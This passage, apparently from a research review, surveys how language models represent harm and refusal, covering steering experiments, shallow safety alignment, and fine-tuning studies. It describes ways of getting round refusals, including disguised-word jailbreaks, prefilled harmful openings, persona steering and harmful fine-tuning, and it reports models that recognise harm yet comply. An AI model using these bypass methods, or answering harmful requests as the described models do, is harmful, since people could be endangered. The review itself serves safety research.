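The researchers also studied a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) that disguised the word "bomb". Claude wrote the word out and began to answer, apparently without connecting it to the request to make one. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response. So, at least in this case, the harmful-request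 features depended on what the user wanted to do, not just on the topic.

Another example looks more like reasoning. Claude would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Neither substance is suspicious alone, so the model had to consider them together. But "never mix bleach and ammonia" is one of the most common household warnings, and the model may have stored the pair as dangerous. A better test would use two chemicals whose reaction the model could work out but had rarely seen a warning about.

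Lindsey and colleagues tested how general the pattern was by examining how the influential features connect across 200 varied harmful prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden backdoors in software, mostly respond to ordinary text such as web pages. They feed into more general features that respond when a user makes a harmful request in a conversation, and these feed into refusal. The team suggests that a model learns about many separate harms from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning later combines them into a general category that triggers refusal. In support, they found very few refusal features when they learned features from ordinary text alone.

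The researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and these maps come from those successes. But OLMo-3 7B, whose developer publishes versions from throughout its training, offers some independent support. Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions separating moral from neutral text had almost settled before fine-tuning began. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor at that stage, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its later form. If other models develop the same way, they learn most of what they know about harm before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning adds the link to refusal.

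In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B harmless requests near the border of refusal, including one from a user who wanted a client to pay for a service. When they activated a feature for scams in an early layer, the model refused to help scam people. When they added the refusal direction instead, it also refused, but its explanation described asking for payment as legitimate. The scam feature seems to have changed how the model understood the request, while the refusal direction mainly changed the response. They tested only three prompts, though, and a model can make up an explanation after it has started to refuse.

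### Recognising harm and helping anyway

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, some requests should register as harmful and get an answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this with plainly worded requests and with some jailbreaks. The jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Their project page describes a detector that reads the harm signal directly. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harm signal largely unchanged.

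Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) show the gap in individual answers to medical requests. In *What the model knows but does not say*, they gave Gemma-3-27B 20 unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. A second model, a *verbalizer*, turned the activations at each token into a short plain-language description. A third model, without access to the requests, labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

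| | Refused (14) | Unsafe but answered (6) | Ordinary questions (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern while reading | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Refusal language while reading | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal language while answering | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Concern appeared while the model read each of the six unsafe requests it went on to answer, so concern wasn't sufficient for refusal. Hauke and colleagues suggest that the model commits to refusing only once it starts writing, but their sample is too small to show this. The model refused all five requests that produced refusal language during reading. With only six answered requests for comparison, that could be chance or a real early commitment. The verbalizer may also miss a signal, or its descriptions may reflect its own predictions rather than the activations. Zhao and colleagues found signs of refusal in the activations just before the answer begins, which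 would fit a slightly earlier commitment than Hauke and colleagues propose.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also found a gap between recognizing harm and refusing, in a multilingual model. The model detected harm in its middle layers, in a form largely shared across languages, but its refusals were uneven across languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers and was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction. When the harm direction was added at layer 10, its effect disappeared before the output. A stronger harm signal therefore did not reliably lead to refusal in this model, unlike in the models that Zhao and colleagues steered.

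Selectively damaging a model gives similar results. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing certain weights impaired a model's ability to produce harmful content but left refusal intact, and that refusal could be impaired without affecting the ability to produce harmful content. The abilities to detect and explain harm were also largely separate from the ability to produce it. Models without the weights for harmful content sometimes refused even to explain or identify harm, so refusal may act partly as a fallback.

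### A switch that depends on character

Refusal can also fail after the refusal signal has formed. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction for a compliant *persona* (the character a model takes on in conversation) by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions not to be. They added it at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

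The persona direction only weakly opposed the refusal direction (cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so it did not simply cancel it. Adding the refusal direction back at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusals to 65.5%. Zhong and Li infer that the persona affects whether a model expresses a refusal, not whether it computes one.

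Their strongest result is weaker than it looks. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, but the researchers had added it at that same layer, so they were largely undoing their own change. Removing it two layers later was more informative and still restored refusals to 85.9%. But because the researchers chose to add the persona late in the network, it could not have acted earlier. The result shows that a persona can block refusal in late layers, but not that personas normally work there. The persona also didn't make Llama reliably compliant, since 56% of its answers under the persona were degenerate and 42% bypassed refusal.

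In another late-layer experiment, some answers no longer declined in the first person but still described the danger. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a direction linked to refusals of harmful requests at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Some of the model's answers changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous or the chemical highly toxic.

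### An assessment or another label?

The simplicity of the refusal direction is not evidence that the verdict is cached, because even a careful assessment has to end in a yes or no. But "harmful" may also be a label that the model learned to attach to certain requests. In that case, the model would have two stored steps, from the request to "harmful" and from "harmful" to "refuse", and would apply no principle at either.

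Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of its moral knowledge a model uses when it refuses. The experiments used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Copying the model's internal activity from its run on one request into its run on the other shifts both the refusal signal and the model's moral judgement. Copying only the part of that activity along chosen directions shows how much of each shift those directions can reproduce, where 1 means all of it.

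| Model | Refusal, harm direction only | Refusal, broad moral directions | Moral judgement, broad moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo, moral content that strongly affected judgement had little effect on refusal, which favours the label. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal responds to harm, not to morality more broadly. But the harm direction reproduced only a third of the shift in refusal, so other differences between the paired requests caused much of it. The comparison also used only 42 pairs, too few to rule out that refusal and judgement depend equally on the moral directions. OLMo is also an unusual model to generalise from, because it refused only about 17% of requests even when the user had the worst intentions.

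Llama's results favour the view that refusal involves a richer assessment and is less separate from moral judgement than a simple switch would be. Its refusals drew on moral content about as much as its judgements did. Removing its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Qwen's result was too uncertain to support either view.

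But a model can draw on a lot of information without applying a principle. A spam filter may add points for "lottery" and subtract them for a colleague's name without representing why fraud is wrong. Lee, Breck and Arditi found what could be a similar case in Gemma, where features for greetings and farewells counted against refusing a request about hugging. These features might help the model interpret the request, or they might just respond to words that rarely occur in harmful requests.

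Some probes that seem to detect harm are detecting wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-4B to detect malicious requests. On one test set they were 98.6% accurate, but this fell to 8.0% once the experiment controlled for patterns of wording, because the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words. An accurate harm probe is therefore poor evidence that a model understands harm. The result doesn't show that the model relies on the same cues, though, since a probe can pick up any pattern that separates its examples.

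Better evidence would be a harm signal that tracks the consequences of a request even when the wording barely changes. It should rise for an unfamiliar but dangerous combination of harmless ingredients, and stay low for a harmless question full of alarming words. If the signal followed the words in both cases, that would favour the learned-label explanation.

These experiments mostly varied how harmful a request was, not what anyone stood to gain from an answer, so benefits need a separate test. Suppose a model believes that the neighbour behind the locked door is unconscious. If its harm signal falls, the new fact has changed its assessment of harm. If the signal stays high but the model helps, something may have outweighed the harm, or the signal may have failed to trigger a refusal, as seems to have happened with the six medical requests. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers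 would have to find a signal for the benefit and show that removing it makes the model refuse again.

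## Why does safety training mostly change the first few output tokens?

Zhao and colleagues found signs of refusal inside chat models just before the answer begins. Refusal training also changes the output most at the start. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that two chat models differ from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. They called this *shallow safety alignment*. It seems to support the cached reading, because a model may learn to say "I cannot" without learning why it should refuse.

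### From stock phrases to a measurement

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of harm, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B refused nearly all of them, usually starting with the same few words. Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

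The researchers then started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. These models had no refusal training, but the share of harmful answers fell steeply:

| Start of the answer | Llama-2 base, harmful | Gemma base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

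With no opening supplied, the chat versions gave harmful answers 0% (Llama-2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time, so the five-word opening brought the base models close to these rates. Base models are trained on many examples of people declining to do things, so they can continue a refusal once it has begun. One of Llama-2's refusals ran to 325 tokens, but a base model could have written something similar given the opening. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

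To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base version, one token at a time. If P(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the base model's, then

KL = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The unit is the *nat*. Suppose the base model would open with a refusal phrase 5% of the time and the chat model does so 96% of the time. Counting every other opening as one alternative, the divergence is

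0.96 × ln(0.96 / 0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04 / 0.95) ≈ 2.71 nats

Now suppose that training moves some later token from 50% to 52%. The same formula gives

0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats

It would take more than 3,000 changes of the second kind to add up to one of the first.

The researchers paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in the answer, they gave both models the request and the harmful answer up to that point, then compared the models' predictions for the next token. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 nats to about 0.5.

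The low divergence at later tokens is informative because it was measured along harmful answers rather than refusals, which both models would continue similarly anyway. It shows that once part of a harmful answer is in place, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Consistent with this, the chance that the chat models would continue with harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening got longer.

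### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the answers used in training. In imitation training, people write the example answers, and they don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In preference training, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

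An extreme case makes this clearer. The probability of a harmful answer that starts with "Sure" is

P("Sure") × P(the rest, given "Sure")

Training can bring this product to zero by setting the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer on its own, but it would complete one every time if "Sure" were already there. Preference training also commonly penalises KL divergence from the starting model, which favours a large change at one token over changes at hundreds.

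Later work has tried to derive the pattern from the *gradient*, the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the weights. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that lowers the expected harm of a model's answers while penalising divergence from the base model. The part of the gradient that comes from position t is

Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens))

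averaged over the earlier tokens. Here y_t is the token at that position, and h_t is the harm to expect from the whole answer, given everything up to and including y_t. The formula means that training adjusts the choice of a token only as far as that choice affects how harmful the answer will turn out to be.

Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Sorry", which always leads to a harmless answer (harm 0), and half with "Sure", which always leads to a harmful one (harm 1). The first token moves the expected harm from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. After "Sure", the expected harm is 1 whatever comes next, so no continuation scores better than any other and the gradient is zero. Young calls the last position that still affects harm the *harm horizon*, and concludes that a shallow model is the best solution to this training objective, so better optimisation or more data wouldn't make the model less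 shallow.

However, h_t depends on what the model tends to write. If the model broke off one in ten of the answers it began with "Sure", the words it used to start breaking off would lower the expected harm, and training would favour them. So Young's proof explains why a model that never recovers from a bad start doesn't learn to, but a model that sometimes recovers could learn to do it more often, at least until training had made bad starts too rare to learn from.

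*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the base model's ability to finish a refusal. In imitation training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. If the base model already expects the rest of a refusal, training on the later tokens changes it little.

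The proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of the next token, but real base models are much less certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which the researchers defend as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the push from each training example is still half its maximum. The argument can still hold because pushes from different examples can cancel. If the base model is evenly split between "request" and "question", and the examples use each word half the time, the average push is zero. The argument therefore depends on whether the base model's predictions already match the refusals it is learning from.

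Bach and colleagues argue instead that gradients weaken with position, because later tokens depend on longer stretches of context and influence fewer predictions. But models can be taught fairly easily to refuse late in an answer with the right examples, which should be hard if position were the main obstacle. The content of the training data therefore seems a better explanation.

This pattern extends beyond refusal. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut off the ends of answers in preference datasets and trained models on what remained. They found that much of what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones is in the early tokens.

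### Training a model to stop

Qi and colleagues tried adding the missing examples. They fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse immediately, and half the time they gave it up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer first and trained it to break off with a refusal, often mid-sentence. They also mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would stay useful.

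Before this training, the model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time after a harmful opening of five tokens and 57.0% of the time after one of 40 tokens. After it, those rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The KL divergence at later tokens rose, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether this skill carries over when the harmful text appears partway through a refusal. With 25 tokens of harmful text, a recovery-trained Llama-2 gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time when the text came at the start and 18.4% when it came later. A version trained only on ordinary refusals gave harmful answers 76.6% of the time when the text came later, so much of the skill did carry over, although Lyu and colleagues describe the transfer as poor.

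Models are less likely to recover from longer harmful openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets, while a version trained to recover refused 47% to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers consider strongly protected, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted a refusal only if a stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that switched to harmless content without one would have counted as failing.

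The researchers could often restore refusal without any training by interrupting the harmful answer and inserting the *assistant header*, the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. Gemma then refused 79% to 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time. The weights hadn't changed, so the models already had the ability to refuse.

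A linear probe on the inserted header did better still, flagging at least 99.7% of the harmful answers for Gemma at that depth, with few false alarms on ordinary tasks. Probes on the answer's last token were less accurate. The harm signal became easier to detect as the answer got longer, unsurprisingly, since there was more harmful text. As with other probes, this one may have picked up on wording rather than any assessment of consequences.

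These results fit the earlier finding that models can represent a request as harmful and still comply. They also suggest that refusal depends on a cue. In the rat experiments, a signal indicated which lever to press, and the start of the assistant's turn may serve as a similar cue for a chat model. Reblitz-Richardson offers a possible reason. At the formatting token where four open models decide whether to refuse, their activity varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens in the three non-reasoning models. Refusal training may have tied the decision only to this low-dimensional position.

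But a cue doesn't have to trigger a stored response. A new turn is also a natural point to assess the conversation so far, which by then contains several hundred tokens of plainly harmful text. A model that weighed harm only at the start of each turn would behave the same way.

### Depth without recovery examples

*Curriculum training* teaches a model from easy examples to hard ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied it to three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal behaviour had already been removed. Each training example contained a harmful request, a safe answer to prefer and an unsafe one to reject. An example counted as easy if the model's own answer was already closer to the safe one. They trained each model in three stages of increasing difficulty, and at each stage they measured its progress against the version from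 the stage before.

Compared with training on the same pairs in random order, this reduced harmful answers on three unfamiliar test sets from 23.5% to 9.9% on average. Harmful answers after a bad start also fell, from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B and by less in the other two models. The training data contained no recovery examples.

Kumar and colleagues measured depth by how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 nats with random order and 9.0 with the curriculum. A reduction of 3.3 nats makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 nats makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

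The random-order result counts against the idea that ordinary preference training can't reach later tokens. This version of preference training trains the model directly on complete unsafe answers, so it lowers the probability of their later tokens given the earlier ones. Young's analysis covers a different objective, which scores the model on answers it writes itself. But models trained in random order still gave harmful answers 34% to 60% of the time after a bad start. Making the wording of one unsafe answer unlikely doesn't ensure that the model will stop, because it can express the same content in other words.

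Young notes that KL divergence at later tokens may not reflect safety, because all positions in an answer share the same weights and changing the opening can alter later predictions in ways unrelated to harm. Young therefore recommends measuring how likely a model is to recover after harmful text. By that standard, the high and sustained divergence that *SAVeR²* (2026) reports after reasoning-based safety training is weak evidence of deeper safety. Training a model to reason in a new style would raise the divergence at many tokens even if the model never recovered after harmful text.

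The curriculum's effect on unfamiliar kinds of harm is more direct evidence of whether the models learned a general rule. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the common categories, they fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The researchers stress that the drop was larger for the rare categories, which is true in percentage points, but training removed roughly three quarters of the harmful answers in both groups. This still suggests that the models learned more than a list of verdicts on familiar requests, although a verdict attached to a general category of harm would produce the same pattern.

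### Does an early refusal mean a cached verdict?

If a user asks the weighing model about the neighbour's door and it has to answer immediately, it does all its weighing while it reads the request, and its conclusion appears in the first word. It opens with "I cannot", where its base version might have opened with "First". After "I cannot", both versions would continue the refusal in similar ways, so the KL divergence between them would peak at the start and then fall. The same would happen with the sorting model, so we can't distinguish the two models by finding that the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens.

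*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment, then a token recording its decision, and then the answer. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and gradually disappeared afterwards. The peak had moved to where the model made its decision, so a peak at the first token may show only that an ordinary chat model has to decide there. When reasoning models decide is a separate question.

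Models' failure to stop after a harmful opening is better evidence for the cached view. A burglary is just as harmful after a model has written forty tokens on how to get through the door. A model that kept evaluating the harm as it wrote should therefore stop partway, whereas a model with a stored refusal tied to the start of its turn would have nothing to make it stop. Most of the models in these experiments kept going unless they had special training or an inserted header.

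There are two other explanations for carrying on. One is that language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, which Lyu and colleagues call *autoregressive consistency*. This tendency could overpower a real assessment of harm. The other is that the model treats its own earlier words as evidence that it has already judged the request acceptable, much as a locksmith who finds half-written instructions in her own handwriting might assume she had already checked the customer's story. On either explanation, the model could have weighed reasons when it first read the request, but the failures show that, in these models, any such reasons don't control the whole answer.

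Stopping partway through a harmful answer is also ambiguous evidence of reasoning, because a model could do it with a cached verdict that works anywhere in the answer. Recovery training teaches a model to produce a stock refusal at many positions instead of one, but it adds no information about why the request is harmful.

### Depth in tokens and depth in reasons

"Shallow" can mean that refusal affects only the start of an answer, or that it rests on few reasons. The second meaning is close to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it what format to use with users.

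The hypothesis was vague about what counts as knowledge, so Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in terms of program length. They asked how short a program that can use the trained model could be and still reach a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, was enough for strong performance. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, so applying the result to refusal is an extrapolation.

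If it does apply, it suggests that training links the model's existing representation of harm to refusal rather than storing a long list of separate verdicts, which would take far more space. That link could still be either a cached verdict or a compiled principle.

Fine-tuning can also change more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on models at different stages of training and found that later training had changed how they used a text to answer a question about it, by altering weights in early layers. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that finding refusal in a few components shows that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

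*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested more directly whether refusals depend on deep reasoning, and concludes that they don't. It switched off the neurons that mattered most for reasoning tasks and found that performance on those tasks dropped while performance on safety hardly changed. However, it measured both abilities with probes on the model's activations, not by whether the model refused. The safety task was also much easier than the reasoning task, and performance on an easy task is more likely to hold up after any kind of damage. The experiment suggests that recognising harmful requests takes little of the reasoning that the other tasks need, but this may be true only of obvious cases.

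A model can have either kind of depth without the other. A recovery-trained model might stop giving instructions for opening the neighbour's door at the fortieth token, even if the user had said that the neighbour was unconscious inside. Its refusal would come well into the answer but fail to account for the emergency. Another model might weigh the emergency carefully before its first word, but finish any burglary instructions that someone else had begun. To measure both kinds of depth at once, researchers could start the same harmful-looking answer after two versions of a request, one with a believable emergency and one without. A model that stopped only when there was no emergency would still be using the reasons for refusing long after the first few tokens.

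## What follows from how easily fine-tuning removes refusal?

If refusal depends on the first few tokens of an answer, a little further training should remove it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this before anyone had measured how shallow refusal was. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. Ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike the examples. The original safety training had used thousands or even millions of examples.

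Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusal, though less. Businesses often fine-tune a chat model on ordinary questions and answers to suit their own product, and both models gave more harmful answers after this kind of training. Qi and colleagues suggested that the fine-tuning might have undone the earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness might have outweighed training for caution.

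These results seem to support the view that refusal is a cached verdict, since ten bad examples might remove a stored link but ought not to remove a principle. This inference depends on what fine-tuning changes, and on whether it would change other trained behaviour just as easily.

### The opening goes first

In their 2024 work on shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat model on harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

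Most of the change was in the first few tokens of the response. Training makes the largest corrections to tokens that the model gives a low probability. The very low probability a chat model gives to a compliant opening normally keeps it from complying, but also makes the correction there the largest. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found the same weakness in five newer models, where harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

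Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a much weaker one on the rest. Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%, and Gemma 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The penalty also helped when the training data was harmless. After learning to summarise conversations, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time without the penalty and 3.2% with it, and the penalty made its summaries only slightly worse. Harmless training hardly reduced Gemma's refusals even without the penalty.

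Most of the damage therefore happens at the opening, but that is also where a model that weighs requests would give its conclusion.

### A small addition to the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked at what safety training does to the weights. They built an artificial language in which each input combined a task with something to perform it on, because "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and dangerous with "bomb". They taught small models to follow instructions in this language, gave them safety training by three different methods, and computed the change in a layer's weights:

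ΔW = W after safety training − W before

The weight change from safety training, ΔW, had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. What it added to the layer's output was nearly at right angles to anything the old weights could produce. Safety training had left the old computation in place and added a small new one that responded to unsafe inputs. As the researchers added back more of ΔW, the models separated safe from unsafe inputs more sharply. Llama chat models showed similar patterns.

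If refusal is a small addition to a model, another small change can cancel it and leave the model's other abilities intact. But Jain and colleagues trained their artificial models to imitate stock refusals by answering every unsafe input with the same single token. The models only had to learn when to produce that token, so they could hardly have learned anything deeper.

Fine-tuning for purposes other than safety can also make only small additions to a model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks produced "wrappers", local changes in later layers around abilities the model already had. If fine-tuning usually works this way, refusal may be easy to remove because fine-tuning put it there, whether the model learned a verdict or a principle.

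### Easier to remove than what?

Easy removal is evidence that a model learned verdicts only if a principle taught with the same effort would be harder to remove, and it might not be. Suppose the weighing model scores the request about the neighbour's door at 5 for harm and 2 for benefit, and refuses whenever harm minus benefit is above 0. Fine-tuning that only raises this threshold to 4 will make the model answer, though it still estimates harm and benefit exactly as before. Raising the sorting model's threshold would also make it answer, with just as little fine-tuning.

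The argument therefore needs a control, another behaviour trained as hard as refusal. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide a partial one in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of either safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of unsafe answers or negative reviews. In both cases, models that had seen more safe answers or positive reviews performed better at first, but deteriorated faster when trained on the opposite kind.

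Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to pre-training behaviour *elasticity*, and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. In their theory, when new training disturbs a model,

size of a dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same constant for every dataset

If a model saw 10,000 times as much text in pre-training as in safety training, further fine-tuning should change its fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training text. The theory relies on strong simplifying assumptions, but in experiments, models did return to their pre-trained behavior faster when they were larger or had more pre-training.

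They also found that training a model back towards an earlier version of itself gave a lower loss than training it forwards. In Llama-2 7B, the gap was larger for ordinary instructions (0.159 against 0.202 in one comparison) than for safety data (0.273 against 0.281). Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and an earlier version's answers may be easier to predict, which weakens this evidence. Still, refusal doesn't seem to revert unusually quickly. The film reviews tested a cheerful tone rather than a principle, so they can't show whether a principle would last longer.

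In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) taught base models to answer the same harmful requests either with fixed refusals or with explanations of what was wrong with each request. The models learned fixed refusals about as quickly as an arbitrary sentence unrelated to the request. The initial training signal at the output layer was also similar for the two, at 58.6 and 54.4, compared with 7.3 for the explanations. Models thus learn a stock refusal much as they learn any other fixed string, which is what we would expect if they were learning a verdict without the reasons for it.

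The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions and measured how often they gave harmful answers before and after:

| Base model | Fixed refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models with explained refusals ended up safer in every case, but partly because they started out safer. In Qwen, their safety declined slightly more than that of the models with fixed refusals. Their advantage was clearest when the researchers trained the Llama models on school mathematics instead. Refusals fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one with explained refusals.

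Explained refusals may last longer, but harmless training still removed about half of them in the best case. The training effort also wasn't equal, because the explanations were much longer than the fixed refusals and closer to what the base models would have written anyway. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of tying the response to the request. A model may also learn to write explanations that play no part in its decision.

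### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Fine-tuning could leave a model's knowledge of harm intact and change only whether the model acts on that knowledge. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. All the training data were harmless, but 84 of the versions complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the original models did.

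The researchers trained linear probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, one set at the last token of the request and another at the last formatting token before the answer. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them. This tests whether the original signal can still be read in the same way, since newly trained probes might have found some other trace of the harm. They measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests scored, relative to the spread of the scores.

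At the end of the request, every version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last formatting token, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Versions whose refusal weakened more also tended to lose more separation there (a rank correlation of −0.87). Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal similarly intact after harmful fine-tuning, so the two kinds of training may remove refusal in a similar way.

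These results count against forgetting as the explanation, but the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from new sources, the versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Some of the loss at the formatting token also reflects general disruption, because a probe for request length got worse there too. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at that token causes the loss of refusal.

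One result suggests that fine-tuning does more than raise the threshold for refusal. If it only raised the threshold, the requests closest to the old one should be the first to get through. But the original models' scores at the formatting token poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned versions would answer (0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing). The requests they answered had moved much further towards the harmless side than those they still refused. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened the link from harm to refusal more for some requests than for others, and it isn't clear why.

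A readable harm signal shows that a model still has a category of harm, but not that it has a principle for when to refuse. To check for a principle, researchers could ask the fine-tuned model to judge requests instead of answering them, using pairs in which one fact changes the grounds for refusal. If it judged that it should refuse to help a stranger open a neighbour's door but should help an ambulance crew open it, it would still understand the grounds for refusal even though it no longer refused. Researchers could then retrain it to refuse one kind of request, such as fraud. If it also began to refuse burglary but still helped in the emergency, it would be using that understanding to decide when to refuse.

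Safety tests of fine-tuned models should score how harmful an answer is, as well as whether it is a refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models often gave safe answers that weren't refusals, so counting refusals alone would exaggerate how much safety was lost.

### Reasoning models that talk themselves into it

Training a model to reason about mathematics, science or code can also make it refuse less. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that developers had trained this way. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. After the reasoning training, they did so for between 60% and 95%, though the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5).

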